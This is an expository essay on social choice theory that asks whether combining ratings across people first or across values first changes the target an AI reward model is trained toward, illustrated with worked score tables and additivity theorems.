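# Does the order of aggregating across people and across values change what an AI should optimize?

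## Two orders of combining, and a case where they disagree

Aggregation means combining many judgments into one. A group that compares options by several values has to do this twice. It combines across people, because people judge differently, and across values, because an option can do well on one value and badly on another. *Value Driven Multidimensional Welfare Analysis* (Argyris et al., 2023) calls this a "double aggregation" and applies it to comparing countries by income and health. The departments of a firm face the same task when they choose a product to launch, and so does a company that trains a chatbot on the opinions of many people. In each case, somebody has to decide which to combine across first. Often the order makes no difference to the winner, but sometimes it reverses the result, even when every member of the group prefers the same option.

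### Why an AI system needs a target

A chatbot typically answers all its users with the same underlying model. Its developers cannot write out the full range of good behavior as rules, but people can usually recognize a good response when they see one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method built on this ability. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a function, called the reward model, to those preferences. The reward model assigns a number to any prompt and response, and further training makes the AI more likely to produce responses with high numbers.

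A standard reward model gives a response the same score whoever is asking. If the people who supplied the judgments agree, one can treat the score as an estimate of something they share. Halpern and colleagues argue that when these people disagree, fitting the model combines their conflicting judgments into one collective preference and fixes a trade-off among competing values. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), commercial incentives also tend to lead developers to one coherent distribution of responses for everybody, because they want scale, consistency and a usable product. They could in principle choose methods that preserve disagreement.

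"Distribution" is the right word because the AI's policy, its rule for selecting responses, may be random. The same prompt can produce different answers.

### The score table

For one option, write down how well it does on each value in each person's judgment, with a row for each person and a column for each value. This grid is the score table, and each number in it is a score. Each person also has value weights, which say how much each value counts for that person and which sum to one. Multiplying the scores in a row by that person's weights and adding up gives the person's overall judgment of the option. In symbols, if person $i$ gives option $x$ the score $s_{ik}(x)$ on value $k$ and gives that value the weight $w_{ik}$, the overall judgment is

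$$u_i(x) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, s_{ik}(x).$$

People can disagree about how well an option serves a value, which is its score, and about how much that value matters, which is its weight. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) imagine four friends who choose between a private car and car sharing by scoring each from 1 to 7 on power, tradition and safety. One friend, who thinks he drives badly, gives the private car a 3 for safety and gives safety a weight of 0.6, while another gives them 7 and 0.2. Some models allow only disagreement about weights. *Projection Optimization* (2025), a framework for training language models on several objectives and several groups, uses the same score on each objective for every group but lets each group weight the objectives differently.

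Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected a real table of this sort for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. About three people rated each response, and in 85.3% of cases they gave it different scores on the same value. Some responses also did well on one value and badly on another. Participants found 20.8% of the responses they rated emotionally aware to be toxic.

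Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) also collected something close to value weights in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Their 1,500 participants rated, on a hidden 0–100 scale, how important various attributes of an AI's responses were to them. Nearly everyone rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness as important, with averages between 86 and 89. Ratings for whether a model should match the participant's own values averaged 54 and varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26. So people's weights differ, more for some values than for others. It is less clear which weights to use, because participants' survey ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular model's response.

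### People-first and values-first

There are two ways to get from the table to one number. People-first aggregation works along the rows: form each person's overall judgment, then combine the people. Values-first aggregation works down the columns: pool each value across people, then combine the pooled values. Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu (2011), in *On measuring deprivation and living standards of societies in a multi-attribute framework*, call these "row-first" and "column-first" procedures. They illustrate them with two people and two kinds of deprivation, where 0 means no deprivation:

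| | Health | Education |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose both attributes count equally and every step is a plain average. Averaging along the rows first gives 0.20 for person 1 and 0.35 for person 2, which average to 0.275. Averaging down the columns first gives 0.25 for health and 0.30 for education, which also average to 0.275, so the order doesn't affect the result in this case.

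Starting with the columns is usually more convenient. A government may have one survey of health and another of schooling, with no record of which sick people are also unschooled, so it cannot fill in anybody's row. Pattanaik and colleagues give this as a reason values-first measures of poverty are so common.

When people have different value weights, the values-first order needs one more step, since the group has no weights of its own until somebody supplies them. The simplest choice is to average the weights as well. With $n$ people, and with a bar for the average across people, the two orders then compute

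$$\text{people-first: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(x) \qquad\qquad \text{values-first: } \sum_k \bar{w}_k\, \bar{s}_k(x).$$

### Two people and two responses

Suppose two people score responses A and B from 0 to 10 on two values, frankness and warmth. Person 1 cares mostly about frankness and person 2 mostly about warmth.

| | Weights (frankness, warmth) | Scores for A | Scores for B | Overall, A | Overall, B |
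|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 8, 2 | 6, 8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Person 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 2, 8 | 8, 6 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Pooled | 0.5, 0.5 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 | 5 | 7 |

Person 1's overall judgment of A is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, and of B it is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4. Person 2's numbers are the same with the two values swapped, so the totals are the same. Both people prefer A, so people-first aggregation picks A.

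Values-first aggregation pools the columns first. A's frankness scores of 8 and 2 average to 5, and its pooled warmth score is also 5. B gets 7 on each. The pooled weights are one half each, so B wins by 7 to 5.

The two orders disagree because they weight the low scores differently. Person 2 gives A only a 2 for frankness but hardly cares about frankness, so that score has a weight of just 0.2 in person 2's own judgment. In the pooled calculation, frankness has a weight of 0.5 for everyone, so the same score lowers A's total much more. Each person rates A highly on the value that matters most to them, but the column averages lose that information. If either person adopted the pooled weights, that person would prefer B, again by 7 to 5. Values-first aggregation therefore picks the option both people would choose if they accepted compromise weights that neither of them holds.

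The two orders can agree even when people's weights differ. For the four friends and their car, plain averages favor car sharing by 4.4 to 3.4 people-first and by 4.3 to 3.5 values-first. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues pool scores and weights separately, as the values-first order does, but they use a more elaborate rule than the average and pool only among people similar enough to accept the result.

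### The Pareto principle

In the example, values-first aggregation violates the Pareto principle, which requires the group to rank A above B if everyone prefers A to B. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that nobody could dispute this principle except on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) quotes his remark, then discusses doubts about the principle. Amartya Sen, another economist, showed that it can conflict with the idea that each person's preferences should prevail within a private sphere.

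Decision analysts, who have long had to pick one of the two orders, raise a different doubt. Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, hold that the answer depends on the kind of group. When people with different value systems each act in their own right, their overall judgments matter and the Pareto principle applies. When they set aside their own preferences for the good of an organization and pool their judgments to act as one, no individual overall judgments remain to respect, and the principle is irrelevant. *My part is bigger than yours* (2024) reports similar advice that the separate judgments should be pooled first if the experts have already agreed on a common framework of assessment.

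The two people in the example have not agreed on such a framework. Person 1 also wants A for its frankness, which person 2 thinks A lacks entirely, while person 2 wants A for its warmth, which person 1 does not see. Agreement that rests on opposing reasons is known as spurious unanimity, and researchers dispute whether it should bind a group.

### What separates the orders

Differing value weights are the cause in the example. They are not the only possible cause.

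The combining rule may be something other than a plain average. In the deprivation table, with equal weights for everyone, the group might judge its condition by whoever is worst off. The people-first order then gives the group person 2's score, 0.35. The values-first order averages the worst health score, 0.3, and the worst education score, 0.5, to get 0.40, which is neither person's score. A second society in which everyone scores 0.38 on both attributes would be more deprived than the first under the people-first order and less deprived under the values-first order.

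Forman and Peniwati give a case with a different rule, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which asks people how many times better one option is than another. Three people compare options X and Y on three equally important criteria. On the first criterion, two of them prefer Y by 2 to 1 and the third prefers X by 99 to 1. The second criterion has the same pattern, but a different person prefers X. On the third, all of them prefer Y by 9 to 1. Each person's own total favors Y. But the method pools the three people's ratios by the geometric mean (multiply them and take the cube root), which gives 2.91 to 1 in favor of X on each of the first two criteria, and X wins overall. The two extreme ratios are enough to cause this reversal, even though everyone gives the criteria the same weights.

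The inputs may also be votes. If people report only which option is better on each value, and the majority decides, the result ignores how much better it is. A majority can then favor one option on each value while a majority favors the other option overall. This matters for AI because reward models are usually trained on something like votes, in which a person marks which of two responses is better but not by how much.

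Chance adds a third direction of combining. A random policy might give A half the time and B the other half, and even a fixed choice can have uncertain consequences. Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, rank options by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their possible outcomes. A group can evaluate each person's prospects before chance resolves (ex ante) or everyone's outcomes afterward (ex post), and again the order can matter.

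### What the example assumes

The calculation treats an 8 from person 1 as equal to an 8 from person 2. Arrow denied that such comparisons between people have any meaning. His impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule based only on people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, including the Pareto principle. Sen found that replacing rankings with numbers does not help unless the numbers are comparable between people. Baucells and Sarin make them comparable through negotiation. In one of their cases, a marketing department would pay ten million dollars to bring a product to market six months sooner, a research department would pay five million, and the two settle on eight million.

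Survey data rarely come with an agreed way to compare one person's ratings with another's. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings would be. Ali and colleagues find that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, but the gap could reflect different judgments of the responses or different ways of using the scale.

The conflict between A and B does not depend on this assumption. Multiplying all of person 2's scores by any positive number still leaves both people preferring A and the pooled scores favoring B. The conflict does depend on comparability across values, because weights have meaning only relative to the scales they multiply. Person 1's weights of 0.8 and 0.2 mean that one point of frankness is worth four points of warmth. If person 1 scored frankness from 0 to 5 and kept the same weights, the scores of 8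 and 6 would become 4 and 3, and person 1 would prefer B overall, by 4.0 to 3.6.

Finally, the averages give both people an equal say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls the corresponding requirement on voting rules anonymity, which means that the result must stay the same if voters trade ballots. People-first aggregation picks A no matter how the group divides the say, because both people prefer A. If the group applies the same unequal shares to both scores and weights, values-first aggregation still picks B until one person's share reaches about 96%.

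## Conditions under which the two orders agree

In the deprivation table, averaging along the rows and averaging down the columns both gave 0.275. Plain averages always behave this way, and so do weighted averages, provided that everyone has the same value weights. Write $w_k$ for the shared weight of value $k$ and $q_i$ for person $i$'s share of the say. Then

$$\sum_i q_i \Big(\sum_k w_k\, s_{ik}\Big) = \sum_k w_k \Big(\sum_i q_i\, s_{ik}\Big).$$

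Both sides are sums of the same products $q_i w_k s_{ik}$, grouped by person on the left and by value on the right. They are equal even if the shares are unequal, and for any number of people and values.

Economists use the same regrouping for payments that depend on both time and chance. Their standard model multiplies the utility of each possible payment by the payment's probability and by a discount factor for its date, then adds the results. Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026) note in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question* that the order of adding does not matter in this model but does matter in the behavioral models that generalize it.

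### Power means

A group may not want plain averages. It may want low scores to count for more, so that a response with one terrible score cannot make up for it easily. Power means do this with a single adjustable number, the exponent $p$. For positive scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$M_p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$, the power mean is the plain average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product of the $n$ scores. Lowering $p$ moves the power mean toward the lowest score, which it approaches as $p$ goes to minus infinity.

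If both steps use the same exponent, the order makes no difference. The row means come from raising each score to the power $p$, averaging, and taking the $p$-th root. Combining the row means starts by raising them to the power $p$ again, which cancels the root. What remains is the $p$-th root of the average of every $s_{ik}^{\,p}$ in the table, and starting with the columns leads to the same expression. A small table with geometric means shows the two routes meeting:

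| | Frankness | Warmth | Geometric mean of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Geometric mean of the column | 2 | 9 | 4.24 |

The corner entry is the square root of both 3 × 6 and 2 × 9. Using different exponents for people and values breaks this equality. With geometric means across values and plain averages across people, the people-first result is 4.5 and the values-first result is 4.74.

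The same point explains the earlier case of judging a society by its worst-off member, which combined a minimum across people with an average across values. If the group had taken the minimum across both people and values, either order would have given 0.5, the lowest figure in the table.

In 1948 the mathematician János Aczél announced which functions give the same result in either order when a single function does all the combining, but he proved this only for tables with two rows and two columns. *Collective judgement* (1999) extends the proof to square tables of any size and applies it to a panel of $n^2$ evaluators divided into $n$ groups of $n$. If a function gives the same result in either order and is continuous and strictly increasing in every input, it must transform each input by one fixed increasing function, take a weighted sum (possibly with a constant added), and transform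 back. For a power mean the transformation is $x^p$, and for the geometric mean it is the logarithm.

### From agreement to a sum

Using a single function for all steps is a severe restriction, since a group might combine people by one rule and values by another, and each person might have their own rule. Mongin and Pivato (2015) drop this restriction in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*. They start from rankings of tables and leave open which formulas produce them. Two procedures count as agreeing if they always put the options in the same order, even if one gives an option a score of 5 and the other gives it 25.

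Suppose a group can compute its ranking people-first, and its final result rises whenever one person's overall judgment rises and nobody else's changes. Then each person has a ranking of possible rows, and when two tables differ only in that person's row, the group follows that person's ranking. Mongin and Pivato call this condition Row Preferences. If the group can also compute the same ranking values-first, it satisfies the corresponding condition for values, Column Preferences. Each value then has a ranking of possible columns, and the group follows that ranking when two tables differ only in that value's column.

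Their Proposition 1 adds two more conditions. Continuity means, roughly, that a strict preference between two tables survives a small enough change in the scores. Coordinate Monotonicity means that raising one score, with every other score fixed, always makes an option better. A ranking that meets all four conditions must be additive. For each cell there is a continuous increasing function $u_{ik}$, and the ranking follows the total

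$$U = \sum_i \sum_k u_{ik}(s_{ik}).$$

Adding the terms of this sum across person $i$'s row gives numbers that match person $i$'s ranking of rows, and adding them down a column gives numbers that match the group's ranking for that value. The functions are unique, except that one can multiply them all by the same positive number and add a constant to each.

The converse is immediate, because the cells of a table have the same sum in either order. So, on a suitable set of tables, the two orders can share a strictly increasing, continuous ranking exactly when that ranking is additive. Taking the minimum in both directions is an exception only because it is not strictly increasing, since improving any cell but the worst leaves the result unchanged.

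The functions may differ from cell to cell, so the proposition does not require people to have the same value weights. In the example with responses A and B, the group could pool frankness by weighting person 1's score 0.8 and person 2's 0.2, and pool warmth with those weights swapped. A would then get 6.8 on each value and B would get 6.4. Adding the two columns ranks A above B, as people-first aggregation does. The earlier reversal came from weighting the two people's scores equally on both values.

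### Why rows and columns are enough

Surprisingly, conditions on whole rows and whole columns determine how each cell enters the ranking. The proof combines results from the economists William Gorman and Gérard Debreu.

Call a set of cells separable if one can compare tables that differ only in those cells without knowing the fixed scores elsewhere. Row Preferences makes every row separable and Column Preferences makes every column separable. Gorman showed that when two separable sets of cells overlap, the cells they share form a separable set, and so do all their cells taken together. (His theorem assumes continuity and that the cells involved really affect the ranking.)

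In an example with two people and two values, F1 and W1 are person 1's scores for frankness and warmth, and F2 and W2 are person 2's.

1. Person 1's row (F1, W1) and the warmth column (W1, W2) overlap in W1. Their union, F1, W1 and W2, is therefore separable.
2. Person 2's row (F2, W2) and the frankness column (F1, F2) overlap in F2. Their union, F1, F2 and W2, is therefore separable.
3. These two unions overlap in F1 and W2, so that pair is separable as well.

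The group can now trade person 1's frankness score (F1) against person 2's warmth score (W2) without looking at the other cells, even though the two scores share neither a row nor a column. Similar steps show the same for every other pair in any table with at least two rows and two columns. Chaining overlapping pairs then shows that every set of cells is separable.

Debreu's theorem now applies. If a continuous ranking depends on at least three components, and every set of components is separable, then a sum of functions, one per component, represents the ranking. The components here are the table's cells, and even the smallest table has four. The theorem would fail with only two components, because "more is better" already makes each one separable, and many rankings that satisfy "more is better" are not additive.

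Debreu's theorem covers a box, a region where each score can vary within its own interval regardless of the others. Mongin and Pivato therefore first obtain a sum in a small box around each table, then combine these local sums into one that holds everywhere.

### An older version about firms

The mathematics began in the 1940s, when the economist Lawrence Klein asked under what conditions a whole economy has a production function linking total output to total labor and total capital, given that each firm has its own. Van Daal and Merkies (1985), in *The Problem of Aggregation of Individual Economic Relations*, lay this out as a table with a row for each firm and a column for each input. One can compute each firm's output from its row and then combine the outputs, or combine each column across firms and then compute output from the totals.

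Nataf (1948) showed in *Sur la possibilité de construction de certains macromodèles* that the two routes give the same answer for all possible inputs only if two conditions hold. Each firm's output must be, after a suitable transformation, a sum of one term for each input, and the rules for combining firms must also be transformed sums. A firm whose output is a product of powers of labor and capital meets the first condition, because logarithms turn the product into a sum. But the totals then have to be products too, so simply adding up all the workers and all the machines does not work in general.

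Mongin and Pivato say that the global form of Proposition 1 would have followed immediately from Nataf's theorem if they had assumed, as Nataf did, that the functions are differentiable and that every combination of entries is possible. Differentiability is an awkward assumption because it is a property of the formulas a modeler picks and corresponds to nothing in people's preferences. According to van Daal and Merkies, however, Gorman had already replaced it with continuity and monotonicity in 1968. The larger gain comes from dropping the second assumption, which extends the result to more tables.

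### When everyone must share one set of value weights

Proposition 1 does not relate one cell's function to another's. Mongin and Pivato's Theorem 1 does, at the price of a stronger condition. In its main application the rows are people and the columns are states of nature, the different ways in which an uncertain situation might turn out. An entry is the utility that a person gets in a state. The new condition, Invariant Column Preferences, is that the group ranks distributions of utility across people in the same way in every state. The theorem also assumes that the same distributions are possible in every state. The group's ranking must then follow

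$$W = \sum_i \sum_j p_j\, u_i(x_{ij}),$$

where the $p_j$ are positive, sum to one and are the same for every person. Read as probabilities, they imply that all the people and the group maximize expected utility and agree on how likely each state is. This bears on the conflict between ex ante and ex post evaluation, and Mongin and Pivato present it as a stronger form of John Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums of utilities. They also let the columns be dates, so that the shared weights become discount factors.

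They do not apply the theorem to people's values. But nothing in the mathematics depends on what the columns stand for, and putting values in place of states gives a result about score tables. Suppose that the group ranks distributions of scores across people in the same way for every value. If it prefers frankness scores of 8 for person 1 and 2 for person 2 to the reverse, it must also prefer warmth scores of 8 and 2 to the reverse. The shared probabilities turn into shared value weights, and person $i$'s overall judgment has to follow

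$$\sum_k w_k\, u_i(s_{ik}).$$

The subscript on $u_i$ means that the function can differ from person to person. One person may see a large difference between a 2 and a 4 and hardly any between an 8 and a 10, while another sees the two differences as equal. But each person must apply the same function to every value, and everyone must use the same value weights.

The reason is easy to see when all the functions are straight lines. People-first aggregation then gives cell $(i,k)$ the weight $q_i w_{ik}$, which is the person's share times that person's own value weight. Two weighted sums rank all columns alike only if their weights are proportional. So if every column has the same ranking, there must be numbers $b_i$ for people and $c_k$ for values such that

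$$q_i w_{ik} = b_i c_k.$$

Each person's value weights sum to one, so adding over $k$ gives $q_i = b_i \sum_k c_k$. Dividing the equation by this leaves $w_{ik} = c_k / \sum_k c_k$. The right-hand side does not depend on $i$, so everyone has the same weights. For curved functions, Mongin and Pivato show that the sum for one column must be an increasing transformation of the sum for any other. Since both are sums over the same people, the transformation must be a straight line, and the rest of the argument is much the same.

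The two people who compare A and B have different weights, so their people-first ranking violates the condition. For frankness, scores of 8 and 2 beat scores of 2 and 8, because 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 is 6.8 and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 is 3.2. For warmth, the second pair of scores wins. Plain column averages treat both values alike, but they produce a ranking that departs from the two people's overall judgments.

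Anyone who averages each value over the same respondents imposes the condition, perhaps without noticing. The group can avoid it by giving a person more say on some values than on others, as in the calculation above with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Mongin and Pivato leave open a similar option for uncertainty, in which the group's preferences vary with the state. Varying people's say across values has two drawbacks. Person 1 gets four times as much say on frankness as person 2, which person 2 may resent. Whoever pools the frankness scores also needs to know each respondent's value weights, so surveying each value separately is no longer enough.

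If the group's ranking of rows is also the same for every person, and the same rows are possible for everyone, Mongin and Pivato's Corollary 1 implies that the group ranks tables by $\sum_i \sum_k q_i w_k\, u(s_{ik})$, where a single function $u$ replaces the separate $u_i$. These are the weighted averages from the start of the section, taken after transforming every score by $u$. They include power means with a shared exponent.

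### Tables that cannot vary freely

All these results concern a ranking of many possible tables. For a single pair of options, the two orders can agree by chance, as they did in the example of the four friends and their car, even though the friends weight the values differently.

Mongin and Pivato's theorem does not require every combination of scores to be possible. For example, a response can hardly be both as brief and as thorough as possible, and the theorem allows for such gaps. But it must be possible to change each score slightly in either direction while holding the others fixed. It must also be possible to move gradually from any possible table of scores to any other. The same must hold among tables that have the same score in a given cell, and among tables that the group ranks as equal.

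Some models of AI training violate the theorem's requirement that one group's score can change alone. In *Projection Optimization*, for instance, groups disagree only about weights and share the same scores ($s_{ik} = s_k$), so changing one group's score changes every group's. The theorem therefore does not apply, and the two orders agree because both reduce to $\sum_k \bar{w}_k s_k$. Disagreement about weights can make the orders differ only when groups also disagree about scores.

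When rating scales are coarse, a group ranking can also respect a ranking of every row and every column without being additive. Suppose two people answer only yes or no on frankness and warmth, and the group ranks tables with more yeses above tables with fewer. Among tables with the same number of yeses, a yes on person 1's frankness or person 2's warmth counts for more than a yes in either of the other two cells. If there is exactly one yes, it is better on person 1's frankness than on person 2's warmth. If there is exactly one no, it is also better on person 1's frankness than on person 2's warmth. This ranking respects a ranking of every row and every column because those two cells are in different rows and different columns. It cannot be additive because a yes on person 1's frankness would have to add more than a yes on person 2's warmth when there is one yes, and less when there is one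 no.

Continuity excludes absolute priorities. For example, a group might rank responses by total safety score and use total helpfulness only to break ties. This ranking also respects rows and columns, and the group can compute both totals in any order, but no sum of ordinary numbers represents the ranking.

### Values that interact

Additivity rules out values that depend on one another. Suppose that helpfulness matters only to the extent that a response is safe, so each person multiplies a helpfulness score from 0 to 10 by a safety score from 0 to 1. Person 1 gives a response 8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, and person 2 gives it 2 and 0.1. Their overall judgments are 7.2 and 0.2, which average 3.7. Swapping the two helpfulness scores lowers the average to 1.3. Swapping only the safety scores also lowers it to 1.3, but then swapping the helpfulness scores raises it back to 3.7. Column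 Preferences therefore fails, because which helpfulness column is better depends on who considers the response safe. Values-first aggregation multiplies a pooled 5 by a pooled 0.5 and gives 2.5 in every case.

The group can restore agreement by multiplying across people as well, since logarithms turn the whole calculation into a sum. But every arrangement of the four numbers then has the same product, so the result does not depend on whether the person who finds the response helpful also finds it safe. A strict safety threshold, below which helpfulness is ignored, is worse. It violates Coordinate Monotonicity, because added helpfulness never improves an unsafe response.

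One reply is that people have described the values badly. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers the view that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one, which looks like an interaction between happiness and virtue. He suggests that getting what one deserves is a further value, and that the total can still be a sum. He treats additivity as a "regulative structural constraint" on how to think systematically about value, more than as a discovery about it.

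For AI responses, redescription would mean asking people to rate "safe helpfulness". If this rating is added as a column beside the old ones, its scores depend on theirs and the cells can no longer vary separately. If it replaces helpfulness, the theorem may apply again, and Mongin and Pivato agree that redescription can sometimes make attributes independent. But raters then combine safety and helpfulness in their heads before filling in the table, so that part of the aggregation is people-first, however the columns are combined later. Redescription therefore preserves additivity mostly by moving the hard step, combining the two values, into the raters' judgments, which the formula doesn't show.

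### A characterization or an impossibility

Mongin and Pivato observe that their results can be read as a case for using additive rankings or, by someone who finds additivity unacceptable, as evidence that at least one of the conditions is wrong. They favor neither reading in every case, and the history they recount shows why. Early economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras wrote the utility of a basket of goods as a sum over the goods. Later economists gave this up because it left no place for complements, such as bread and butter, or substitutes, such as butter and margarine. Sums over time have lasted longer, although they have trouble with habits, because what a person consumes today can change the value of what they consume tomorrow.

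Scholars also disagree about whether people could share the same weights. For probabilities, Mongin and Pivato report that the philosopher John Broome treats this requirement as a restriction that people could meet, while Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont treat it as impossible to meet. The answer depends partly on what the probabilities represent, since those that already reflect outside information are more likely to coincide than those formed before any. For discount factors, Mongin and Pivato lean toward thinking the requirement is impossible to meet.

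Value weights seem closer to discount factors. Members of a firm who have agreed on common criteria might come to share the same weights, but chatbot users have no such agreement, and the survey by Kirk and colleagues suggests that their weights differ. For such a group, the theorem implies that no method of aggregation can follow each person's overall judgment, pool every value by the same rule, and also meet the remaining conditions.

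Researchers who combine along one direction only usually require that a better part make a better whole, without making the stronger assumption that every set of parts is separable. This leaves room for fairness between people, or for habits over time. With two directions, requiring that better rows and better columns both make a better table implies full separability. Li and colleagues conclude that a group that wants interactions has to give up one of the two requirements. Keeping the row requirement allows a rule that counts helpfulness only when the same person judges the response safe, while keeping the column requirement allows one that counts it only when the group as a whole judges the response safe.

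## People who weigh the same values differently

When people's value weights differ, plain averages can favor one response people-first and another values-first, as they did with A and B. The distance between the two totals follows an exact formula. People-first aggregation averages the products of weights and scores, while values-first aggregation multiplies the averages. Statisticians call the difference between an average product and a product of averages a covariance. For value $k$ and option $x$, the covariance across people is

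$$C_k(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_{ik}\, s_{ik}(x) \;-\; \bar{w}_k\, \bar{s}_k(x).$$

Adding over the values gives the people-first total minus the values-first total:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(x) \;-\; \sum_k \bar{w}_k\, \bar{s}_k(x) \;=\; \sum_k C_k(x).$$

The same formula works for comparing two options if we replace each score with A's lead over B. Person 1 gives frankness a weight of 0.8 and thinks A leads on it by 2 points. Person 2 gives it a weight of 0.2 and thinks A trails by 6. The average product is (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6) / 2 = 0.2, and the product of the averages is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, so the covariance is 1.2. Warmth also contributes 1.2, because the two people's weights and leads are swapped. The sum, 2.4, is the difference between the values-first result, where B leads by 2, and the people-first result, where A leads by 0.4.

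The gap is large when the people who care most about a value also score the options on it differently from everyone else. It depends on the covariance between weights and scores, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. In the example that product is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the gap is as large as this much disagreement allows. In a large group where weights are unrelated to scores, the gap is close to zero however widely people differ. The covariances for different values can also cancel each other out.

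If a person raises their ratings of an option by the same amount on every value, the gap between the two totals doesn't change, because each person's weights sum to one. For example, if person 1 rated A two points higher on every value, both totals would rise by one point. The gap depends on whether people rate an option especially high or low on the values they care about most.

### When the gap vanishes

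If everyone has the same value weights, every covariance is zero, and so is the gap, whatever the scores. The gap is zero for every possible table of scores only if everyone has the same weights, because each score $s_{ik}$ in it is multiplied by $(w_{ik} - \bar{w}_k)/n$, which is zero only when person $i$'s weight on value $k$ equals the average.

A group usually needs the two orders to pick the same option and can tolerate different margins, but this doesn't allow a weaker condition. Weighted sums that rank all tables the same way must have proportional weights, as they must for single columns, and proportional weights that both sum to one are equal. So if people's weights differ even slightly, the two orders will rank some pair of options differently, provided that scores can vary freely.

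The gap also vanishes when everyone gives the same scores, even if they weigh the values differently. When comparing two options, people only need to agree on how far one leads the other on each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) assumes roughly this in modeling the choices of train travelers. Its method learns one shared set of scores and a separate set of weights for each group of similar people. A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to sequences of decisions and cites medicine as a field where people nearly agree on what the values mean.

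They check the assumption with a measure called coherence, which counts how often the shared scores put two options in the same order as a person does on a given value. Perfect coherence would not close the gap, because people can agree on the order and disagree about the distance. Keep the weights from the frankness and warmth example, and suppose both people think A is franker and B is warmer:

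| | A's lead on frankness | A's lead on warmth | A's lead overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (weights 0.8, 0.2) | 2 | −7 | 0.2 |
| Person 2 (weights 0.2, 0.8) | 5 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Pooled (weights 0.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | −4 | −0.25 |

Both people prefer A, and values-first aggregation picks B, although nobody disputes which response does better on which value.

Another way to reach shared scores is to split a value into narrower ones. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, observe that many people associate security with gun control, while others associate it with being able to defend themselves with a gun. They suggest replacing "security" with "public security" and "personal security". Both sides could then agree on how a gun law affects each value and disagree only about which matters more.

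Applying this idea to A and B removes the conflict completely. Frankness as person 1 understands it and frankness as person 2 understands it become two separate values, and warmth is split the same way. Each person gives no weight to the other's versions, and both can accept the same four scores for each response. The average weight is 0.4 for each person's more important value and 0.1 for their less important one, and values-first aggregation now gives A 6.8 and B 6.4. So the values-first result depends on how finely the values are divided, while the people-first result did not change. The drawback is a longer list of values, and here the division went so far that each person has a private set of columns.

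### More say for those who care more

A group can also keep its list of values and change how it pools them. On each value, give every person a share of the say equal to that person's value weight divided by the group's total for that value:

$$r_{ik} = \frac{w_{ik}}{\sum_j w_{jk}}.$$

Pool the scores with these shares, then combine the pooled scores with the average weights as before. The average weight $\bar{w}_k$ is the group's total divided by $n$, so the totals cancel:

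$$\sum_k \bar{w}_k \Big(\sum_i r_{ik}\, s_{ik}\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \sum_i w_{ik}\, s_{ik} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i.$$

For A and B, the formula gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the same shares that restored A's lead of 0.4 earlier. If the group gives people unequal shares $q_i$ to begin with, then $q_i w_{ik}$ replaces $w_{ik}$ throughout.

Decision analysts have used a similar decomposition. Baucells and Sarin show that when each person's utility is a sum over attributes, group weights and group evaluations of the attributes are enough to express the group's utility. They also find that, under some conditions, agreements between pairs of people about a single attribute determine the rest. The shares above suggest why. If persons 1 and 2 agree to divide the say on frankness 4 to 1, then $0.8\,q_1$ must be four times $0.2\,q_2$, so $q_1$ and $q_2$ are equal, which also settles the division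 for warmth.

Whether this still counts as values-first depends partly on why someone wanted to start with the columns. The procedure does produce a pooled score for each value, which a developer can inspect and explain. But separate surveys of each value are no longer enough, and the pooled scores mean something different. A plain average of frankness scores estimates how frank the group finds a response, while the weighted version estimates how frank it seems to people who care about frankness.

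That may be an improvement if those people pay closer attention to it. The change is harder to justify for a value that depends on a factual question, such as the risk of an accident, since someone who worries a lot about accidents may misjudge how likely they are. Members of a firm who have agreed to pool their expertise would have good reason to refuse the change. For the two people judging A and B, the weighted version mainly restates their overall preferences in a different form.

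### Exaggerated weights

Value weights that sum to one are like proposals for dividing a budget. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) point out in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* that voters can easily manipulate an average of such proposals. A voter who wants a 60–40 split can ask for 100–0 to pull the average toward 60–40.

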